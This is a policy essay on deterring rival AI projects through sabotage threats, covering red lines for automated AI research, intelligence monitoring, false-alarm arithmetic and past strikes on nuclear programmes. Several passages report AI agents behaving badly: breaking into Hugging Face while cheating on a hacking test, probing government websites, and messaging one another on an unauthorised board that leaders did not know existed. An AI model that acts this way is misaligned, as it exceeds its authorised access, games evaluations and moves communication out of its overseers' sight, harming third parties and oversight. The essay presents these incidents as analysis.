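A red line drawn close to the dangerous activity prohibits little else, but rival states must then judge quickly and correctly whether a project has crossed it. Drawing the line earlier in development gives them more time to judge, but also prohibits a lot of harmless work.

AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines for autonomous research, and even supporters expected them to be hard to apply. One said that the more concrete a line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger people care about. Another feared that lines set too early would hinder useful work. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That description fits a chip limit, which applies regardless of what the chips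 are doing but doesn't require trusting anyone's judgement about whether a model is dangerous.

Abecassis favours drawing the line early. Waiting for a recursion would mean reacting as late as possible, and he doubts that states could watch closely enough or move fast enough. A slightly earlier line, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, would help little because those abilities arrive as part of general progress and keep growing after training. He suggests drawing the line at physical inputs instead, either advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in data centres, because he thinks states could both see a violation there and stop it. He acknowledges that this regime would forestall advanced AI altogether and delay some of its benefits.

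This drawback matters little to MIRI, which wants a halt anyway. It matters much more to a government that counts on AI for economic growth and military strength. That government would face the drawback too, since it could hardly forbid its rival to do what it was doing itself. Early lines also require more resolve. A leader might risk a confrontation over a recursion that seemed about to end the country's independence, but probably not over a half-built data centre that might contribute to one in several years.

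Hendrycks and Khoja would start with the recursion line and move to earlier lines if it turned out to be too close to superintelligence. They expect inspections to make this possible, and the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this reasoning circular, because the threat needs a line that rivals can monitor, and they cannot monitor the recursion line without inspections.

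### The recursion line in 2026

Developments at two American companies in 2026 give some idea of how the recursion line would work in practice. In September, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Chan and colleagues, citing the same company post, give 1% in March. The 26% covers work that AI systems completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure should be treated with some caution.

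The share of work AI does is also an awkward basis for a threshold, because it doesn't measure speed. If AI did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Even if AI did 90% instantly, the speedup would be at most tenfold. The real speedup also depends on how much AI helps with the work people lead, which the 26% leaves out.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said people still set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour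 tasks still needed human intervention. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, the company's newest model family, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

Neither company had crossed the recursion line as worded, because 26% is well short of full autonomy and an intern works under direction.

METR published a newer and more independent estimate in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for about eleven weeks. METR concluded, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with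 great uncertainty. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A rival who inferred the pace of progress from the size of training runs would have missed the acceleration. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

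A rival could have borrowed a more lenient test from Anthropic's own safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability improvements. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of it.

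People with good access to the company also reached different answers. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider the doubling threshold met, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, it declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second about where the company's research is heading.

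A foreign government could therefore have argued that the line was crossed in July, based on METR's suspicion, or on 10 November, based on Anthropic's own declaration. Its opponent could have replied that the line had not been crossed, since people were still in charge. The government would also have known less than METR, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's estimate drew on models that Anthropic had not released.

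Chan and colleagues recommend that countries clarify whether and how they would deter "scale-ups of automated AI R&D" by others. This wording fits 2026 better than a threshold of full autonomy, because it also covers scale-ups that fall short of full autonomy. But it doesn't specify how large a scale-up is too large, so a rival might object to every leading laboratory at once.

### Weeks or years

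Drawing the line at full automation is useful only if the recursion that follows is slow enough for rivals to stop it. Abecassis cites the view that it could go too fast for rivals to identify it and respond, and Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks. They reply that most projections put superintelligence months to years after a recursion starts, which would give rivals plenty of time.

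The speed of AI progress depends on whether AI systems improve their own research ability faster than the remaining problems get harder. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, or r, which is roughly how many times the quality of AI software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means a larger effective workforce. If r is 1, each doubling in quality takes as long as the last, because it needs twice as much research but there are twice as many workers to do it. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the amount of research needed, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

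Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no bottlenecks intervened, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But the estimates rest on limited historical data, and both chips and training time could slow progress. Experiments need chips, and if they need proportionally more as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not produce this speedup. Large training runs can take three months or more, although developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model.

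These figures support Hendrycks and Khoja on the beginning of a recursion, while Abecassis's worry applies better to the later part. A rival who noticed full automation on the first day would have more than a year before progress became ten times as fast, but if it spent most of that year confirming what it had seen, it would then face a project making a year's progress every month or two. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon a government could be certain enough to act. The 2026 figures are discouraging because even METR, working inside the company, could only narrow the speedup to between 1.3 and 3.

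It is also not known when a project would first trigger a response. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, but neither forecast amounts to full automation.

### Steps too small to punish

The gradual approach that Mazarr expects can also be a deliberate tactic, known as salami slicing. Delaney imagines the United States slowly adding data centres and enlarging its training runs, so that China never sees a clear break. A leading company might also advance gradually without intending to deceive anyone. MIRI expects the help that AI gives such a company's researchers to increase smoothly. The share of research that Claude led rose by about four percentage points a month on average between February and August 2026. It is hard to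 identify a month in that period when a rival should have attacked rather than waited.

Defenders of MAIM reply that a red line can deter without being precise. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to legal standards such as "reasonable", which influence behaviour even though no statute defines them exactly. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory: no published rule determines exactly when a NATO country would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that some red lines are too vague, and think that a rival would not know what to expect from a threat to respond to "AGI".

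The reply has some force, because small risks add up. If a state took twenty steps towards a recursion and faced an independent 5% chance of a serious attack at each, it would have about a 36% chance of completing all twenty without suffering one. A cautious government might well stop early, but it would have to keep believing that the risk was 5%, and each step that went unpunished would be a reason to think the risk was lower.

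The comparison with aircraft is also weaker than it looks, because an aircraft that strays over a border can turn round and leave things much as they were, whereas a laboratory keeps what it learns from each step towards a recursion. Its rivals are therefore in a worse position each time they let a step pass. A vague line also weakens the assurance that Schelling thought a threat needs, because a state that holds back can't be sure it has done enough to avoid a response.

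Hendrycks and Khoja propose limited sabotage as a signal, which might make the line clear when words fail to. Delaney expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show Washington where the limits were and leave time to negotiate. That could work against a recursion that took a year or two, but one that took weeks would probably be over before the two governments had agreed on what the first attack meant.

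## Observing a rival's AI progress and misreading it

A government that has drawn a red line has to find out whether a rival has crossed it, usually without the rival's help. It can observe the inputs to an AI project, such as buildings, electricity and chips, fairly well. Algorithms, unreleased models and intentions are much harder to observe, and they are the main things that distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary project.

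### What outsiders can observe

Satellites can photograph a large data centre from the day builders clear the ground. Repeated images show the pace of construction. Analysts can roughly estimate how much electricity the site will use from the size of its substation and the number of cooling units. Thermal images help once the site is running, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat.

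Analysts can estimate how many chips a site can run from the power it draws. If a site draws 140 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site can run about 100,000 chips. Misidentifying the type of chip would change the estimate, but probably not enough for analysts to confuse a frontier project with a small one.

It is harder to work out what the chips are doing. An intelligence service with detailed electricity records might be able to tell a large training run from customer use, because customer demand rises and falls over the day, while the training run keeps its chips busy day and night for weeks. A recursion would be harder to recognise, because it would largely consist of many copies of existing models running at once, which is also how a company serves its customers. The company could switch a data centre from serving customers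 to automated research without changing anything that a satellite could photograph.

Analysts sometimes miss much more obvious changes in how a site is used. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command drew up strike coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show a school, according to Military Times, which cited sources who had described the preliminary findings to CNN.

Chip shipments are another visible input. Sales figures, customs data and export licences give a rough count of how many advanced chips each country has bought. The count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that a company rents in another country's data centres. It also doesn't show how the buyer plans to use them. In an example from an AI Frontiers essay by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is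 actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

Private companies can do some of this monitoring from open sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chinese firm claimed to have located more than 100 American warships within days by cross-checking ship and flight data. US officials and former analysts took the growth of these firms seriously but doubted that they could penetrate stealth communications. A firm watching AI projects would probably face a similar limit, since it could count buildings and chips but not read a laboratory's internal messages.

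A rival can test a publicly released model, and can also examine its weights if they are open. But this shows only the minimum the company can do, because it may have a better model that it has not released. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the July break-in at Hugging Face to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The model was similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so estimates of the company's training compute probably would not have singled it out. Outsiders learned about it because its agents had attacked another company.

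In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but the same inference would be much weaker for AI. Leading AI companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so a laboratory that stops publishing may only be protecting its profits.

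A government needs spies or intercepted communications to learn a rival's internal test results, how much of its research AI does, and what the people in charge plan. Arnold thinks this is easier for China, because security at Western laboratories is lax and open societies restrict what their own counterintelligence services can do. Leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government that can monitor its citizens much more freely. The United States would therefore have to rely more on evidence from buildings and chips, which makes it more likely to misjudge what a Chinese project is for.

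Spies are also limited to what people in the laboratory know. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages on an unauthorised board. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity later that month, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know that the board existed, so an intelligence service reading their email would not have learned of it either.

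### Arnold's argument and the reply

Arnold objects to MAIM mainly because it relies too heavily on compute, chips and data centres as measures of progress. New algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much, and outsiders cannot count them. He also expects AI to improve in bursts too quick for spies and analysts to follow. A rival would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories and several in Europe, many with more than one site.

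More intensive spying could make matters worse. A document showing how close a rival is to superintelligence may also help the spy's country build it first, so the rival has reason to treat monitoring as theft. The rival also has reason to spread false information that makes it look further behind than it is.

Arnold thinks MAIM could work if states fixed these problems, and he suggests tracking more indicators, including talent and energy. This would help a government that combined them carefully, but one that reacted to any single indicator would only get more false alarms, since each can look suspicious for innocent reasons.

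Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Governments would be poorly informed with or without MAIM, but their doctrine affects how they respond to a doubtful warning. If the United States and China followed Mazarr's alternative of resilience and steady investment, a false alarm might lead one of them to spend too much on its own AI. Under MAIM, the same false alarm could lead it to sabotage the other's. MAIM therefore requires more accurate intelligence than a less aggressive policy would, and governments would need that intelligence before inspections exist to provide it.

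### How many alarms would be true

Even a fairly accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose that 2% of rival AI programmes are secret bids for dominance, and that a system catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 programmes, 20 are secret bids, and the system flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 ordinary programmes, so 18 of its 67 alarms, or about 27%, are true.

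The share of alarms that are true is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of programmes that are secret bids, d is the share of secret bids that the system catches, and f is the share of ordinary programmes that it wrongly flags. The result depends much more on some of these figures than on others.

| Case | Secret bids | Bids caught | Ordinary programmes flagged | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
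| Starting figures | 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| Bids are rarer | 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 8% |
| Bids are more common | 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| Half of programmes are bids | 50% | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| The system catches more bids | 2% | 99% | 5% | 29% |
| It makes fewer false accusations | 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% |
| It makes more false accusations | 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| It demands stronger evidence | 2% | 60% | 1% | 55% |

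Most of the alarms come from the ordinary programmes, so catching nearly every bid barely helps, while reducing false accusations helps a great deal. The usual way to reduce them is to demand stronger evidence, but then the system misses more of the real bids (8 out of 20 in the last case).

A second source would help if its errors were independent of the first's. If two independent systems with the starting figures both flagged a programme, the chance that it was a secret bid would be about 87%. But real sources are rarely that independent. A new data centre built for ordinary customers will appear in satellite images, electricity records and chip imports, so three warnings may all have the same innocent cause.

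The chance of a false alarm also grows over time. If a government assesses ten ordinary programmes once a year, and each assessment has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40% in the first year and 92% within five years. A regime that has to last until the two sides agree on inspections would very probably have to survive at least one false alarm.

No government could measure these error rates in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that developers have to train AI to detect nuclear launches on simulated data, since there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks. A system for detecting bids for AI dominance would have the same problem, because nobody has seen such a bid.

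The 2% is also a guess, and it may be much too low for the leading laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how much AI could speed up research. If a government already thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is making a secret bid, an alarm raises its estimate to 95%. The same alarm would raise an estimate of 2% to only 27%, so two analysts who agree about the satellite images could still disagree about whether the country is in danger.

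An alarm that is 27% likely to be true is still a reason for concern, because the danger is now more than thirteen times as likely as it seemed before. The obvious response is to look more closely, if there is time. Whether to act on such odds depends on the consequences of attacking and of waiting.

### Past intelligence failures

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was about to gain a large lead in long-range missiles. The Soviets had launched the first satellite, their leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and official US estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, using new satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of the launchers then in place to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. Analysts had relied heavily on Soviet production capacity because they could not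 see how many missiles had been built. A government would make a similar mistake if it counted a rival's chips and assumed that the rival would use them for a recursion.

The missile gap ended when observation improved, but in 1983 Soviet officials had plenty of information and might still have misread it badly. That September, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it to his superiors as a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites this as the most prominent public case of a machine error nearly causing a nuclear war.

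In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials feared that it was cover for a real attack, and the Soviet military put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. For two years, Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been under orders to report possible signs of a surprise attack, such as lights on late at night in government buildings. Some reported such signs without believing that they meant anything. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. But intelligence officers with a checklist of suspicious activity at AI laboratories, where people also work late, could easily produce the same kind of reports.

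The closest precedent for a maiming attack on a false alarm is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States and its allies launched partly to remove weapons that did not exist. According to an American intelligence estimate of October 2002, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators later found that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles and ended the nuclear programme in 1991. Most American agencies had thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, although specialists at the Energy Department correctly believed the tubes were for rockets. An informant had fabricated reports of mobile biological laboratories. Saddam Hussein also acted as if he had something to hide, because he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons.

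An earlier underestimate made this mistake more likely. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much more advanced than American analysts had believed. This made the analysts more willing to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. A government surprised by an AI breakthrough might react to the next warning in the same way.

### The surprise over DeepSeek

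Western governments have already had a much milder surprise of this kind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched some of the best American models on reasoning tests. According to Arnold, it cost much less than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Share prices fell sharply, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value in a day. Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised".

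Before releasing R1, DeepSeek released a preview of it in November 2024 and published a detailed report on its base model in December. Analysts could therefore have anticipated R1 from public information, but only if they took seriously a company with limited access to the best chips. They would have been less likely to notice an algorithm that a laboratory kept secret.

Some people then overestimated what DeepSeek had achieved. A widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run of the base model, not the earlier research and experiments. These misjudgements did no lasting harm, because R1 did not give China a decisive lead and nobody was threatening to bomb data centres over it. Under MAIM, a government that had underestimated and then overestimated its rival might have been deciding that same week whether to attack.

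### Errors from AI in intelligence work

Intelligence services also use AI to interpret what they collect, which introduces its own errors. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a case from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. A report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

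Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts that an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which made them look as reliable as any other report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely and discovered the error.

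In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) argues that this was a more real danger than the rogue AI scenarios that have dominated public debate. The headline may exaggerate, because China might have responded to a boarding with protests rather than force. The account also depends on anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. But the analyst was trying to detect a secret weapons programme from a shipment of goods with several possible uses, and governments would have to do much the same with AI chips.

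*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine and stop looking for its mistakes. It expects this bias to be worst while people overestimate a new technology. Petrov doubted his warning system before anyone acted on it, but the officials in 2026 checked the report only shortly before the boarding. AI could still make intelligence more accurate overall, since it can compare far more images and documents than people can. But a government that expected a recursion to move quickly would have less time to check its conclusions.

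### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Under MAIM, a government that found intruders in one of its AI laboratories would have reason to suspect the start of a maiming attack. That inference became less reliable in 2026 because AI agents at several companies broke into outside systems without anyone telling them to.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not know which model the system used, and had informed law enforcement. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still could not name the attacker. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in while looking for the answers to their hacking test.

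The agents had begun the break-in by 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July. For those nine days, neither the victim nor OpenAI knew who had done it. OpenAI described the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". That description applies only to the intrusion, because people had started the test and deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards for it.

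Suppose the agents had instead searched for answers at a Chinese AI company. Chinese investigators would have found stolen credentials and what looked like a large, organised team. They might eventually have traced the activity to a leading American laboratory, although the agents had routed some of it through an account on an unrelated service. The US government would have denied involvement, and so would OpenAI, which for the first nine days would not have known that its agents were responsible. Once it found out, its explanation would have sounded like an excuse.

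Looking for a motive would not have helped the investigators much. Most of the agents had already found the correct answers by cheating, but they continued the attack because they wrongly believed the test also checked how they had reached those answers. OpenAI says the operation did nothing to improve their scores.

Hugging Face and OpenAI settled the matter quickly because they cooperated and each had an interest in finding the truth. Rival governments would have to share sensitive records to do the same, and neither could be sure that the other's records were complete.

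On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used public information on US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that these included two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, and that OpenAI found no access to accounts or private data there. Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a simple hack on an Education Department website, without success. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems unintentionally.

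Most of this activity was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. According to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026), the incidents OpenAI reviewed mostly involved routine research on public web pages. But Transluce found activity aimed at other federal agencies and several states, some of it "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". If investigators cannot always trace such activity when its likely source is in their own country, a foreign government would probably find it harder.

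These incidents make warnings of sabotage less reliable, much as false accusations did in the earlier calculation. If stray agents doubled the share of innocent programmes that a system flagged, from 5% to 10%, the share of alarms that were true would fall from 27% to 16%. A state that carried out an attack could also blame a stray agent, and its victim would have trouble proving otherwise, which makes limited sabotage even harder to use as a signal.

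*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which states would share information about the military machine-learning systems they deploy. It would be modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to keep encounters between their ships and aircraft from escalating. However, an agreement limited to military systems would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents belonged to a private company and were being tested.

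## Past sabotage and strikes against weapons programmes

Governments have often had to decide whether to attack a weapons programme they could not see clearly. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear programmes. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. The first was a failed British commando raid in 1942 on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. He also describes many attacks that governments considered but abandoned, which are just as relevant to AI.

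### American plans against China

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fear of a rival's AI could lead states to sabotage it. They point out that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The US government considered this repeatedly and at the highest level, but it never attacked.

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to reconstruct US planning against China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China, from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, air attacks on nuclear facilities and a tactical nuclear strike. But General Curtis LeMay, in his covering note, called overt force unrealistic. If the United States acted alone, it had to expect retaliation and escalation,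 and China might break any agreement it signed under pressure.

LeMay thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender. So in July Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained". In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid by 300 to 500 men. Kennedy asked whether China would shoot down their planes. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

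Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished the first detailed civilian study of the options in April 1964. He thought an attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years. China would probably then start again, build underground and strengthen its air defences. The United States might not know about all the important sites, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He had concluded in an earlier study that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States. He therefore thought the threat didn't justify the risks of an attack. President Lyndon Johnson, who was running for election that year, also wanted to avoid a confrontation. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

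China's test showed that the doubts about targets were justified. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and suspected that a site at Baotou contained a plutonium reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium instead, and the Baotou plant made a material used in enrichment. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou running.

The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities during their border conflict in 1969, when China already had a few nuclear weapons. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react, and the Nixon administration let Moscow know that it opposed an attack. China agreed to talks in the autumn. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders were ready to attack or were using the threat to make China negotiate. An attack might have left China with a few bombs, and it would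 have risked a long war with a huge neighbour.

Most of the reasons for restraint in the 1960s also apply to AI, including poor intelligence, the risk of retaliation and the prospect of only a temporary delay. Robert Johnson's view that the weapon would change little may not apply, because a government might expect superintelligence to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage. Supporters of MAIM can therefore argue that fear would outweigh caution this time. But Kennedy was also badly frightened, and support for an attack weakened once officials studied what it would involve.

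### Osirak and al-Kibar

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs. The reactor was subject to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN nuclear watchdog. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, which Fuhrmann says killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian.

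Scholars disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, credits the strikes on Iraq and Syria with much longer delays than the technical damage alone would have caused. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the strike delayed Iraq substantially, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

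Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she says that Iraq had built Osirak to acquire know-how rather than to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the secret programme.

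A strike can destroy valuable equipment and still bring the bomb closer, because the target may respond by working harder. Suppose a programme needs ten more years at its present level of effort, and a strike adds five years of work. If the government doubles its effort, it will finish in seven and a half years, sooner than without the strike. In this example the strike backfires if effort rises by more than half. Nobody can do this calculation reliably for Iraq, because nobody knows how hard Saddam would have pursued a bomb if Israel had left the reactor alone.

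Israel's second strike is less controversial. In September 2007 it bombed a reactor that North Korea had helped Syria build at al-Kibar, before the reactor began operating. Syria bulldozed the remains and never rebuilt it, but the strike can't be credited with the whole delay because civil war began in 2011. Israel had first asked the United States to do the bombing. President George W. Bush thought it would be militarily easy but expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country.

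Few leaders condemned Israel, and Syria did not retaliate. Israel did not publicly admit to the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so neither government had to respond to a public challenge. Similar silence after an attack on an AI project would also help to limit escalation, but it would make the attack a weaker signal.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. It made them run at harmful speeds while the operators' instruments showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially confirmed their role.

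According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the vulnerable centrifuges. Officials in the Obama administration reportedly estimated that sabotage had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran replaced the broken machines and that its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Both claims could be right if Iran would otherwise have expanded faster. Iran also improved its ability to carry out cyberattacks in the following years, although Stuxnet was probably not the only reason.

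The Stuxnet attack caused no known deaths and did not start a war, which makes it the most encouraging precedent for MAIM's milder forms of sabotage. But much of its effect depended on engineers not understanding why their machines were failing, and that advantage ended once the attack was discovered. The United States reportedly tried a similar attack on North Korea, which already had nuclear weapons, but failed because it could not get the software into the country's isolated systems.

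### The attacks on Iran since 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on a much larger scale in June 2025, in a 12-day campaign. The United States joined by bombing the three most important sites, Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which IAEA inspectors have never visited.

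Iranian officials said afterwards that the country had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* explains that Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons need, probably survived. The IAEA had put the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them, according to PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium*.

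President Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A preliminary American intelligence assessment leaked in June 2025 put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon soon after put it at one to two years. The later war has made these estimates out of date, and nobody has been able to check a new one against the condition of the sites.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the war's targets again included nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA's reports in June differed very little from those issued just before the war, as The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* describes. The new strikes may still have achieved something, but inspectors cannot enter the sites and have little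 way of telling.

Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, agreed on new inspection procedures with Grossi in Cairo in September, and declared the agreement dead on 20 November (IAEA, 2026). A year later, inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of the 60% uranium or of 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). They did not know exactly where the underground Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). The United States and three European powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

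The IAEA has not concluded that Iran is building a bomb, but it says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. The strikes wrecked a great deal of equipment but left foreign governments knowing less about the uranium that matters most, and perhaps less able to tell when another attack would be justified.

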